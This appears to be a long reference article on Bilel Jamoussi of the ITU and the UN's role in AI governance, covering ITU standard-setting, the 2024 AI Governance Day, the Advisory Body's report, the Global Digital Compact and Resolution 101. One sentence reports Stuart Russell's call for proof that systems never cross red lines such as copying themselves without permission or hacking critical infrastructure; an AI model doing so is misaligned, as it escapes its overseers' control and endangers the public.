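# Bilel Jamoussi on the United Nations' role in AI governance and AI Governance Day

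## Bilel Jamoussi, the ITU and its work on AI before 2024

Bilel Jamoussi is a computer engineer and a senior official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. He is Deputy Director of its Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), which supports the experts who write the ITU's technical standards. He also helps run AI for Good, the ITU's programme and yearly Geneva summit on useful applications of artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has spoken on panels, in interviews and on a podcast about what the UN can contribute to AI governance, the rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. He has mostly discussed technical standards and who gets to help write them.

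Before joining the ITU in 2010, Jamoussi spent 15 years at Nortel, the Canadian telecommunications company, where he was Director of Technology and Standards, according to his ITU biography, *Bilel JAMOUSSI*. He has a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University and holds 23 US patents. He also edited an internet standard on MPLS, a technique for steering traffic along set paths through a network. Besides his post as deputy, he heads the department that looks after the ITU's study groups, the expert committees in which members draft standards. He organised the World Telecommunication Standardization Assemblies of 2016, 2022 and 2024, where members set the standards programme for the next four years.

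The same biography credits him with managing AI for Good and says he "co-founded" it. A second profile, AI for Good's *Bilel Jamoussi*, omits the founding and focuses on standards and partnerships. The claim is plausible given his rank in the bureau, but it rests on one text, written by the ITU about its own official.

In 2022 he ran for director of the bureau as Tunisia's candidate. The official results in ITU's *الانتخابات* ("Elections") give him 65 votes, against 93 for Seizo Onoe of Japan and 21 for Thomas Zielke of Germany. The ITU held its next elections in Doha in November 2026, but Jamoussi's post was not on the ballot. According to ITU's *The election process explained* (2025), member states elect only five managers: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the three bureaux. A deputy director is a member of staff. Onoe, the only candidate, was re-elected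 on 13 November, and 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his second term as January 2027 to December 2030. Jamoussi's AI for Good profile still listed him as Deputy Director after the vote.

### The ITU and its members

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it became part of the UN system in 1949 (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Much of its work is still technical coordination, such as keeping countries from interfering with one another's radio signals and managing claims to satellite orbits. It has 194 member states and, unusually for a UN agency, over 1,000 member companies and universities. Its three sectors, for radio, standardization and development, each have their own bureau in Geneva.

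Governments hold final authority over the agency. They meet every four years in the Plenipotentiary Conference, which elects the leadership and sets the agency's mandate. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states controls the budget and oversees how the staff carry out the conference's decisions.

### How an ITU standard comes about

A technical standard is an agreed specification or guideline, such as one for how two pieces of equipment exchange signals or how to measure a system's energy use. The ITU calls its standards "Recommendations". Work on one begins when a member, whether a government or a company, sends a written proposal to a study group. Each study group covers an area of technology. Study Group 5, for example, is developing standards for assessing the greenhouse gas emissions of AI systems. Experts from the membership discuss the proposal, combine it with others and revise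 the draft over successive meetings.

Most drafts then go through a fast procedure, which ITU's *About AAP* describes. Once the study group judges the text mature, it gives its "consent", which starts the approval process but does not itself approve the draft. A last call follows, normally of four weeks, in which any member state or company in the sector may comment. If nobody raises more than typographical errors, the draft becomes a standard. If there are substantive objections, the study group's experts try to resolve them. The chair, in consultation with the TSB, then decides whether the revised text goes out for an additional review, normally of three weeks, or back to a full meeting of the study group.

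At that meeting the study group can approve the text, fail to agree on it, or move it to the Traditional Approval Process, a slower procedure in which the ITU formally consults governments. A rule change recorded by ITU (2006) allowed member states to declare at this point that late edits had introduced policy or regulatory implications. A text that touches on public policy can therefore be moved to the slower process even if the engineers are satisfied with it.

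The fast procedure dates from October 2000. According to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, the ITU approved standards only at the end of each four-year study period until 1988, and approval still took about nine months in the late 1990s. The new procedure cut that to as little as ten weeks. The first two standards to pass through it, both on connecting access networks to local telephone exchanges, took even less time. According to Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process*, last call opened on 29 January 2001, the comment period closed on 28 February with only favourable comments, and the study group's management declared approval on 1 March. These figures are measured from consent and exclude the earlier drafting, where disagreement takes up time.

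ITU standards are voluntary. Manufacturers follow them mainly because their equipment has to work with other companies' equipment. A standard becomes binding when a national regulator writes it into its rules and bars equipment that doesn't meet it, or when a buyer puts it into a contract. For example, an ITU standard for marking AI-generated video would not require any company to mark its videos until a government or a customer demanded it.

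The ITU also has binding instruments, but these are treaties, which governments find much harder to agree on. *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*, by Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that works on digital rights, reports that when governments revised the International Telecommunication Regulations in 2012, fewer than half of the members signed because many objected to including the internet. Voluntary standards largely avoid such disputes, but they depend on others to give them force.

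Staff like Jamoussi play a supporting role. The bureau organises meetings, advises chairs and publishes results, while members propose, draft and approve. Under the ITU's approval rule, Recommendation A.8, the Director of the TSB announces a last call when the study group's chair requests it. Jamoussi explains the process and argues for it in public, but he cannot commit the ITU to a position on AI that its member states have not taken. He also has an institutional stake in the argument, since the ITU gains work and standing if governments come to treat standards as a main tool of AI governance.

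### Multilateral and multistakeholder

Governance is multilateral when governments decide among themselves, and multistakeholder when companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in the decision alongside them. The ITU's members have been divided over this distinction for years, chiefly in relation to the internet. According to Alexander, the United States and its allies wanted to keep a system in which private bodies and governments cooperate from the bottom up, while Russia and China favoured control by governments. Her account is that of a participant, since she was the senior career official who managed the end of US government oversight of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses.

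Alexander thinks the quarrel is fading, but it was still going on at the time of the Doha conference. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists proposals there on the security of the domain name system and on internet identifiers. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the existing arrangements, opposed extending the ITU's remit to such matters.

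ITU officials present the agency as both multilateral and multistakeholder. In *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now*, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, its Secretary-General since 2023, called Geneva "a global hub for multilateralism" and pointed to ITU groups "open to all interested parties". Those groups draft early specifications on subjects such as AI in health, with the World Health Organization, and AI in farming, with the Food and Agriculture Organization.

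The double claim is reasonably accurate for the ITU's technical work, where a company can propose text in a study group and object to a draft during last call, and an outside researcher can join one of the open groups. It is much less accurate for the ITU's governance, because only states vote on the leadership, the budget and the mandate. Global Partners Digital reports that some delegations at the 2022 conference proposed language on coordinating more closely with multistakeholder internet bodies and on opening certain policy discussions to more participants. The conference rejected both proposals. Jamoussi and others who call the ITU inclusive are therefore describing its standards work more accurately than its governance.

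### How the ITU came to work on AI

The ITU and several UN partner agencies held the first AI for Good summit in 2017. They wanted to find uses of AI that would speed progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health, education and the environment that UN members set for 2030. The summit became a year-round programme with online talks, start-up competitions and standards workshops. By November 2025 it had over 50 UN partners, according to ITU (2025).

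Jamoussi's part in the programme before 2024 fits that practical purpose. His AI for Good profile lists sixteen sessions between October 2020 and December 2023. Ten are labelled "AI and cities", and most of the others concern health or the environment. None is labelled as a governance session, although one webinar in January 2021 dealt with AI and law.

Alongside the summit, the ITU took on a coordinating role inside the UN. It and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, co-chair the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together almost 50 UN bodies. The group drew up ten principles for the ethical use of AI, grounded in human rights, and the UN's leadership endorsed them in 2022. The principles apply to the UN's own organisations, for instance when a relief agency uses a model to help allocate aid, and place no duty on governments or companies.

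Member states gave the ITU's AI work a formal basis the same year, at their conference in Bucharest. Resolution 214, published as ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), was the agency's first resolution specifically on AI. It is narrow, directing the ITU to "continue the work on AI related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to foster networks on which others can deploy AI, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The Secretary-General is to keep working with other agencies through AI for Good and to report every year to the Council.

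The resolution contains nothing on regulating AI, and the word "standards" appears only in a preamble that acknowledges the work of other organisations, among them UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Resolution 214 mostly confirmed work that was already under way, although it is commonly called the ITU's AI mandate and the ITU treats it as the guide for its programme. Global Partners Digital judged at the time that it would leave the ITU's mandate unchanged and lead to little more than guidance documents and toolkits. It also warned that states might later use the text to extend the ITU's AI work into areas that other bodies handled. No statement by Jamoussi on the resolution from the time of its adoption has been found.

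The work grew, and by November 2025 the ITU counted over 470 AI standards. That figure includes standards still in development as well as published ones, and many of them are about using AI to run networks. The ITU Secretary-General's 2026 report to the Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, had "Standards and Policy" as one of its three headings.

The United States, which had helped propose the resolution in 2022, resisted this kind of growth. In September 2026 President Trump announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence" and dismissed international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The US proposal for the Doha conference would have written the new name into Resolution 214. It would also have barred ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation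 and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. African, Arab, European and Asian states and Australia suggested modest changes in five other proposals.

The outcome of the American text is not yet public. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists priorities from the close of the conference, including secure and interoperable use of AI, international AI standards and help for developing countries with skills. The list keeps the term "AI" and does not mention governance. The provisional Final Acts would show what happened to the text, but only authorised ITU users could access them when the conference ended.

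### Why governance joined the agenda

Resolution 214 dates from October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Within months, governments around the world were asking how to deal with widely available, general-purpose AI systems. Bogdan-Martin called the AI for Good summit of 6 and 7 July 2023 the "first opportunity" for leading voices on AI to hold a global meeting on governance since the rise of generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

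She named four concerns. Countries with little technology of their own needed a say, and 2.7 billion people were still offline. Biased AI systems could deepen existing inequalities. Automated decisions had to be transparent, and somebody had to be accountable for them. Nobody had settled who may own, pool or use the data. None of these is particularly a telecommunications problem, and finding good applications does not resolve them. Even if a hospital system works well in a trial, for example, people still need to know whose records trained it and who is responsible for its mistakes.

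The ITU had no authority to make rules on such questions, but it could host debates about them at the summit. Under Resolution 214, it was to keep working with other agencies through AI for Good. Jamoussi's two listed sessions that week, workshops on cities and health on 5 July, were still about applications. In 2024 the ITU added a separate AI Governance Day to the summit week, and Jamoussi was on the programme.

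## The first AI Governance Day, May 2024

The ITU held its first AI Governance Day in Geneva on 29 May 2024, just before the two-day AI for Good summit. By then many governments and organisations had published principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, and some had begun to turn them into law. China had a registry of algorithms, the US president had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the EU's AI Act was months from entering into force. *AI Governance Day* (2024), ITU's official report on the event, calls such principles vital but often too abstract to apply directly. The organisers subtitled the day "From Principles to Implementation".

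In her welcome address, *AI Governance Day*, Bogdan-Martin (2024) said that the summit's "much sharper, stronger focus on governance" was new, and that the risks of AI were what kept people awake at night. She also cited an ITU survey in which 85% of member states had no AI regulations or policies. According to the report, that figure covers only the states that answered, and the report does not give their number. Even so, the figure helps explain why governments would come, since a ministry with no AI policy has a lot to gain from hearing how others wrote theirs.

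### Format and attendance

The morning was for invited guests and buyers of a "Leaders Pass". About 200 people sat at tables of ten, each meant to include ministers or regulators, UN staff, people from industry, universities or civil society, an expert adviser and a notetaker. ITU staff tried to balance regions and gender in the seating plan. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could repeat what they had heard but not reveal who had said it. They filled in about 150 cards with points they found useful, and the ITU worked these into its report. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford University, moderated the day. According to Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, the university's AI Governance Initiative helped the ITU plan the event. The afternoon consisted of panels, which the ITU opened to the public and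 streamed online.

In the closing session, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, said the morning session had drawn 45 ministers or their representatives, 25 regulators, 25 UN representatives and over 100 people from industry and academia. He said more than half came from developing countries, and that 1,500 people were on site by the evening. These figures come from the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* (2024).

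Two weeks earlier, ITU (2024) had announced ministers and regulators from over 70 governments, "nearly half" of them from developing countries. That share refers to governments, while Lamanauskas's refers to everyone in the room, so comparing them does not show that the share rose. He also counted a total of 70 ministers and regulators, so the number of governments was probably a little lower than announced. All these figures come from the organiser, but they suggest that developing countries had a much larger presence than they usually have when companies and rich states discuss AI. However, nobody at the tables was there to take decisions.

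### The three themes and the poll

Each table discussed one of three themes. The first was the landscape of AI governance, for which the ITU's report lists 14 national and 29 multilateral initiatives. The report also sorts subjects by the level at which governments might regulate them. It lists AI in warfare and cross-border data flows as international subjects and consumer protection as a national one. Standards appear on both the international list and a mixed list, for subjects where international guidelines leave room for national differences. Some participants wanted global coordination to keep large technology companies from setting the standards.

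Discussion of the second theme, implementation, produced proposals for third-party certification of AI systems and for an international AI governance agency with experts and citizens on its advisory board. However, Emma Theofelus, Namibia's communications minister, told the public session in her summary of the morning that countries could build on existing institutions and did not necessarily need new ones. The report records both positions without endorsing either.

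It also discusses "compute governance", or rules for the computing power that AI needs. Regulators can detect and count specialised chips and data centres more easily than they can inspect data or algorithms. Cloud companies could therefore keep records for regulators, check their largest customers' activity and act against breaches. This would mainly catch large training runs, since people can train and run smaller models on ordinary hardware.

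The third theme was inclusion and trust. According to the report, one in three people worldwide was still offline in 2023, developers train generative models mainly on English text, and many people fear that foreign suppliers will capture much of the economic value. Participants suggested sector-specific certificates designed with input from more regions, and taxes on computing power to push companies towards inclusive and trustworthy systems.

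These are notes from separate tables, without names or votes, so readers cannot tell how many participants backed a given idea. The ITU states in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily reflect its views or those of its members.

The organisers held a live poll at the start and end of the morning. Participants rated their agreement with five statements on AI in general, on a scale from 1 to 5, and five on AI governance, on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the scales have different midpoints, 3 and 2.5, it is unsafe to compare scores between the two sets. The ITU published the results as two pairs of charts, but its text does not include the averages, the number of respondents or any discussion of whether opinions changed, which was the reason for asking twice. Even with full figures, a poll of invited guests would be weak evidence of what governments or the public think. The results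 should not carry weight as evidence of support for a UN role.

### The UN's role

A panel on how the UN system could advance AI governance brought together the heads of the ITU, the United Nations University, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the International Labour Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization. Much of the discussion concerned the uses and effects of AI in their own fields, such as retraining workers and growing more food with fewer resources.

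When the moderator asked for recommendations on governance, the answers were general. Gilbert Houngbo of the International Labour Organization wanted the UN to lead in coordinating its agencies with other bodies. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University called for a platform where people from richer and poorer countries could develop AI together. Bogdan-Martin asked for better coordination and wider inclusion. None of the recommendations in the ITU's report would give the UN new powers over governments or companies.

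In her welcome address, she said that any governance effort must include technical standards, human rights and other UN values, and help for countries that lack skills. She also argued that too few people control AI, and that the UN should work with governments, companies and civil society to spread that power more evenly.

The most detailed case for a UN role was in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI had finished earlier that month. The group surveyed 44 UN entities and interviewed ten of them. The respondents named over 50 laws and instruments that apply to AI directly or cover related areas such as privacy, cybersecurity and labour rights. These include UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which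 protects privacy and fair trials whatever technology a state uses.

Lamanauskas cited the number in the closing session as a sign of how much the UN was already doing. It is weak evidence of that, because the agencies chose the instruments themselves and the authors state that they did not assess the instruments' quality or classify them legally. The total also combines binding treaties with guidance and toolkits, including one for police forces. It shows that many parts of the UN have work relevant to AI, but it doesn't measure how well any of that work restrains a company or a government.

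The white paper is more cautious about standards than most of the speakers were. It warns that market forces may not be enough to produce standards for fundamental research, and that the people who write standards need expertise from the Global South, civil society and affected communities. It adds that a monitoring mechanism might be necessary to see who adopts and applies the standards.

For comparison, they describe how other agencies check compliance, but caution that AI is more decentralised than nuclear energy or aviation, so these models would not transfer easily. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states keep to their nuclear commitments under legally binding agreements. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states against its standards but cannot enforce them, though many national laws treat them as a minimum.

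During the morning session the participants also heard by video from Singapore, where the High-level Advisory Body on AI was holding its last meeting. The UN Secretary-General had appointed this expert group in October 2023 to advise on international AI governance. Carme Artigas, its co-chair, said that it had held more than 40 consultations with over 1,000 experts, and she set out six conclusions:

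- policymakers need reliable and timely scientific information on AI
- existing governance efforts should be linked through regular dialogue
- countries should cooperate on standards
- the Global South needs support to avoid an AI divide
- countries should pool money, expertise, data and computing power
- a coordinating mechanism should keep these efforts from fragmenting

Only one of the six is about standards. The others deal with science, money and political coordination, and the ITU is at most one of several bodies that could host them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, pointed to the next step, a UN summit in September 2024 at which member states could include AI in a Global Digital Compact.

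Lamanauskas closed the day by arguing that governments should be pragmatic about governance, because technology will always overtake them if they wait for treaties. The point is fair, but it also suits his agency, which mainly produces voluntary standards.

### Jamoussi and the standards panel

Jamoussi moderated two panels that afternoon. The first, on open and proprietary language models, included speakers from the Linux Foundation, Google, Meta, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation called for standards to define what counts as an open model. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta replied in effect that openness is a matter of degree, since Meta releases its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but not the training data. The ITU's account quotes only the panellists, so it doesn't show what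 Jamoussi thought.

The second panel, half an hour on AI standards, is more informative. Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024) contains the fullest record, but software produced the transcript and the site does not guarantee its accuracy. The transcript misspells names and runs some speakers' words together, and the summary credits one panellist's remarks to another. The wording below may therefore be inexact, although the ITU's report confirms the substance of the panel. By Digital Watch's count, Jamoussi spoke for just under four minutes.

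His guests were Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC); Sergio Mujica, head of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); and his superior, Seizo Onoe. Their three organisations coordinate through the World Standards Cooperation. Jamoussi introduced the session by saying that the day's discussions had often turned to basing governance on standards.

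He first asked Metzger where the three bodies stand among the many organisations that write standards. Metzger described them as old and complementary, with processes built on transparency, inclusion and consensus. He added that regulators take a strong interest in their standards. In Europe, 80% or more of the standards in the IEC's field are IEC standards or derive from them.

Jamoussi said that the ITU, ISO and IEC had "hundreds of years of experience" between them and that AI was "just another topic, another technology, another frontier". Their combined age is indeed hundreds of years, since the IEC dates from 1906, ISO from 1947, and the ITU is older than both. His point was that a committee that knows how to collect proposals, settle objections and approve a text can use the same procedure for AI as it did for video or electrical safety.

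He then asked Mujica how the organisations coordinate in practice. Mujica said they need to coordinate because the field is crowded, and governments and companies are confused about which standards to use. This is partly because ISO works from the bottom up. Members in 170 countries ask for new standards, and nobody in Geneva plans the whole. The three organisations have therefore asked their technical management boards to compare work programmes. Sometimes they only exchange information, and sometimes they write a standard together, as they did for compressing ultra-high-definition video. Mujica thought it equally valuable to keep two of them from writing the same standard.

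Jamoussi also defended the slow pace of standard-setting. He said he could produce a standard in two weeks with two or three hired experts, but it would lack consensus and leave developing countries without a voice. He later added that standards bodies had to engage those countries actively, not just invite them.

Jamoussi asked Onoe how standards help governments reach policy goals. Onoe answered that laws set rules and standards provide practical tools for upholding them. For example, a law may require companies to protect personal data, and a standard can specify the security controls needed to protect it.

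The last full round was about AI itself. Metzger and Mujica mostly described the work of a joint ISO and IEC committee, which had produced or begun guidance on explaining how models reach their results, unwanted bias, and human oversight. In December 2023 the committee also published a management standard that helps organisations assign responsibility for AI risks. Mujica thought that agreeing on definitions alone would be a large contribution, because people use words such as "risk" in different senses.

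Onoe said that the ITU had published over 100 AI standards and was working on about 120 more. Other speakers that day added the two figures together to get "over 200" or 220, and the ITU's later count of over 470 similarly combines published and unfinished standards. The ITU's report quotes Lamanauskas as saying that the agency "has 220 technical standards for AI", but in the transcript he specified that only around 100 were complete. According to an ITU slide presentation, those 100 or so were among more than 4,000 ITU standards in force. Most of Onoe's examples were again about using AI, and the closest to governance was a new project on verifying where images and other media come from. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much the ITU was contributing to the control of AI.

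Jamoussi ended with a yes-or-no question, asking whether the panel could reassure "the governors of AI" that the World Standards Cooperation was coordinating the AI standards landscape, and that they could rely on the three organisations to keep cooperating and to include other efforts. The answer was "of course". Jamoussi apologised for putting his guests on the spot and said he had expected a yes.

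### How far governments can rely on the three bodies

He asked only the leaders of the organisations concerned. The ITU's report accurately calls their response "unanimously positive", but all three were assessing their own organisations' work. No regulator or company on the panel could say whether the coordination worked for them.

The more modest claim that governments find standards useful has some independent support. Earlier that afternoon Mercedes Aramendia, head of Uruguay's communications regulator, said that standards help authorities to regulate and give companies a reference to follow. The three organisations also backed their promise with a project announced during the summit. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024), they would work together on standards for watermarking AI content, verifying media and detecting deepfakes, and would look for gaps in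 existing standards. The video standard shows that such cooperation can succeed. It is harder to judge how often they avoid duplication, because Mujica gave no example of a project that one body had dropped in favour of another.

The day also gave reasons to doubt the larger claim of coordinating "the AI standards landscape". The ITU's list of initiatives includes AI standards from the IEEE, an engineers' association outside the World Standards Cooperation. Lane Dilg of OpenAI told the safety panel that her company had built a standard for tracing the origin of images into its image generator. That standard came from another outside group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and largely overlaps with Onoe's new project. The three organisations can invite such groups to cooperate but cannot direct them.

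The UN's own advisers evidently also saw more work to do. In September 2024, they proposed a new body to keep a register of AI standards and identify where more were needed, according to ANSI's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024).

Even with perfect coordination, someone would still need a way to check that AI systems follow the rules. The ITU's report says that current technical methods are often insufficient to measure whether governance frameworks are working. It calls this a "paradox" because people complain that regulation lags behind technology, but the tools for monitoring AI also lag behind regulation. Developers lack a clear way to define and implement fairness. People cannot easily find out whether a company trained a model on their data, and methods for verifying that someone is training a large model are at an early stage. There are also no comprehensive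 tests for safety. This list appears to come from briefing notes that outside experts helped to prepare, so it probably reflects specialist opinion more than the views of the 200 participants.

AI differs here from the older topics Jamoussi had in mind. If a manufacturer departs from a video standard, the video won't play, but a hiring system can depart from a standard on bias for years without any visible fault. Metzger acknowledged this difficulty on the panel. He said experts at the IEC, which runs schemes that test and certify products, had not yet worked out how to assess products that use AI.

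The joint project on deepfakes has a similar limit. A watermarking standard helps people recognise AI content from companies that apply it, but unmarked AI content remains hard to detect, according to the ITU's report. People spreading disinformation have good reason to leave the watermark out.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke at the event, argued that standards should require mathematical proof that a system will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without permission or hacking into critical infrastructure. His argument appears in ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, an account of a press briefing before the summit. The standards that Jamoussi's guests described were mostly guidance on managing risks, and none called for such proof.

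## The case for including every country, and the Global Digital Compact, 2024

In September 2024 the UN produced two documents that addressed requests from the first AI Governance Day. One was the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members served in a personal capacity. The other was the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted by consensus on 22 September. Both are based on the view that every country should help govern AI. Jamoussi made a similar argument about technical standards that autumn, around the time of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in New Delhi.

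### What the Advisory Body and the Compact asked for

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counts the countries left out so far. The body checked which governments were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a G7 statement and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

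The count depends on which initiatives the body included. The G7 and the G20 pick their own members, so most countries never had the chance to endorse their texts, and the body left out UN instruments such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The count is good evidence that a small group of mostly rich countries wrote the best-known declarations, but it is weaker evidence about standards, because nearly every state already belongs to the ITU.

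In its seven recommendations, the body turned the conclusions Artigas had presented in May into specific proposals. It proposed a scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, and a policy dialogue at which governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year. It also proposed a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for the use of training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

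The seventh proposal, an AI standards exchange, was the closest to Jamoussi's work. Standards organisations would work with technology companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to keep a register of definitions and standards, look for gaps, and debate the quality of the standards and the processes behind them. The body said the exchange was needed because standards organisations had no common language and words such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definitions.

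The available counts of AI standards support this. The body found 117 from the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE together by June 2024, up from three in 2018. At the end of May, however, Onoe had claimed over 100 for the ITU alone, and Karen McCabe of the IEEE had claimed around 150 for her organization, according to ITU's *AI Standardization Roundtable Report* (2024). These figures cannot all be based on the same definition of an AI standard.

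None of the proposals would be binding. At a press conference in August, recorded in UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), an Associated Press reporter asked how the UN could keep countries from treating its standards as just a guidebook. Artigas replied that the UN had a proven record on global problems and that a technology affecting every sector needed coordination. Her reply gives a reason for the UN to host the talks but doesn't answer the question about compliance. Her colleague Seydina Moussa Ndiaye said it was up to each member state to take the recommendations into account.

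Member states adopted part of the list in the Compact, agreeing to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both a year later, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Member states also called for AI standards and more help with skills, but left cooperation on standards to the standards organisations. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* calls the inclusive participation of all states and other stakeholders its "cornerstone". Artigas said her group had shared its work with member states while they negotiated, which explains the overlap with the Advisory Body's report.

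The ITU hosted members of the advisory body in Geneva in March 2024 and planned two detailed sessions on standards with ISO and IEC, according to ITU's *Council AI Activities Information Session* (2024). The final report mentions the ITU as a source of expertise on standards and of staff for the new office. The office would report to the Secretary-General so that no single agency controlled it.

### Jamoussi's argument for inclusion

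Jamoussi made his case for including every country in interviews that were mostly about telecommunications, with AI as one example. His case concerns the standardization gap, the difference between richer and poorer countries in their ability to help write and apply international standards. When the interviewer in Developing Telecoms' *Setting the standard* asked him why countries that make no telecoms equipment should take part, he gave one reason about writing standards and one about applying them.

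Jamoussi said that if only 40 developed countries take part, the experts miss the requirements of "the other 180". The numbers are rough, since the 40 was hypothetical and the total exceeds the ITU's membership. The experts also miss inventions such as M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. He cited World Bank figures showing that 1.7 billion adults had no bank account, but two-thirds of them had a mobile phone. Engineers in countries where nearly everyone has a bank account have less reason to think of such a service. He added that the 2.4 billion people still offline live in developing countries, so manufacturers who hope to sell to them need to hear what they want.

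M-PESA is a good example of an important invention from a country few people associate with standards. But it does not show that any standard turned out worse because Kenya was absent, and Jamoussi did not name one that did.

His second reason was that a country would be unable to implement a standard if it had not been "part of the journey." Officials and engineers who attend the meetings hear large and small companies argue over the options, so they understand the reasons behind the final wording, which may not be clear from the text alone.

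"Unable" is too strong, because many countries use the ITU's standards for optical fibre and telephone numbers without having helped to write them. In the same interview, Jamoussi said that ITU-standardised fibre carries more than 90% of internet traffic and that telephone numbers connect 9 billion devices. The argument works better for standards that call for local judgement, such as the ITU's indicators for smart cities. A city has to collect 130 data points, and Jamoussi said that collecting them shows a minister which data nobody is gathering. Standards for managing AI risks are closer to this kind, because a hospital or ministry has to interpret them for its own case.

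He applied the argument to AI only briefly. He said developing countries worry that AI is widening the digital divide, and that guidance approved by the whole assembly would "increase the safety of AI", but he did not explain how. One possible link is bias. The Advisory Body wrote that large parts of the world are "data poor" and that AI systems that fail to reflect their languages and cultures can be biased. Experts from those places are more likely to notice when a test leaves out their population.

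### Participation and remedies

Jamoussi thinks the gap is narrowing. He told Developing Telecoms that when he joined the ITU in 2010, "probably" 20 or 30 countries took part in the assembly, while 140 had registered for New Delhi, with 30 ministers, mostly from developing countries. The earlier figure is his recollection, and no assembly took place in 2010. If it is even roughly accurate, most members did not attend even though all had the right to.

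In an interview with Telecom Review Asia, Jamoussi cited as one remedy the ITU's Bridging the Standardization Gap programme, which tries to get experts from government, industry and universities in all countries to take an active part in standardization. He said the ITU was "almost halfway through" but did not explain how it measures progress. He also wanted more small companies from developing countries to take part. Women made up 30% of participants at the assembly, and he hoped to reach at least 35% and to see more women chair study groups.

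Other measures bring the work to the countries. Burkina Faso had hosted two regional study group meetings the year before. Close to 20,000 students and professors, many in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, had joined competitions to build AI solutions using computing power from Amazon. Jamoussi saw the competitions as a way for people to enter standards work by building working software.

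The assembly backed these efforts without committing much money. According to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), members revised the resolution on the standardization gap to encourage mentoring, training courses and fellowships. A new resolution on young experts relies on reused materials and voluntary contributions to limit the cost to the bureau. The limited funding is a serious weakness, because a small ministry has to pay an expert's salary and travel for years before a draft becomes a standard.

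### Shared terms first

At the 2024 AI Policy Summit in Zurich, Jamoussi explained why many AI standards are still general. Someone in the audience had asked whether ISO's standards leave organisations too much leeway. Cindy Parokkil of ISO defended the leeway, saying it lets each organisation apply a standard in its own context.

According to Zheng in *Navigating AI Standards*, Jamoussi answered that standards come at different levels. Products from different manufacturers will work together only if the specifications are detailed. In a new field such as AI, the first step is often a glossary. Once people share a language, they can write guidelines and then more detailed technical frameworks.

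This fits the Advisory Body's complaint about undefined terms, and it strengthens the case for taking part early. A country that joins only when experts are writing detailed specifications will find others have already settled what "fairness" or "risk" means. However, the sequence does not guarantee that the later stages will follow, because experts can agree on a definition of bias and still disagree about how much of it a lending system may show.

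### The New Delhi assembly and Resolution 101

The assembly met from 15 to 24 October 2024 with more than 3,300 delegates, according to Barrionuevo's *The World Standardization Assembly. The future of innovation*. The assembly adopted eight new resolutions, one of them on AI. The full title of ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) limits it to AI "in support of telecommunications/information and communication technologies".

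Within that field, the study groups are to continue their work on applying AI to areas such as network operation, energy use, reliability and security, and to keep the resulting standards up to date. The Director of the TSB is to share information with members, look for ways to cooperate with other organisations, and give developing countries technical guidance. The resolution also instructs ITU management to support AI for Good in finding practical uses of AI.

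The proposals came from the Asia-Pacific group, from a regional group of former Soviet states, and jointly from Australia, Canada and the United States. The Internet Society notes that several were broader in scope than the final text. A study group could cite Resolution 101 for a standard on AI that predicts faults in a mobile network, but would find little support in it for a standard on AI that screens job applicants.

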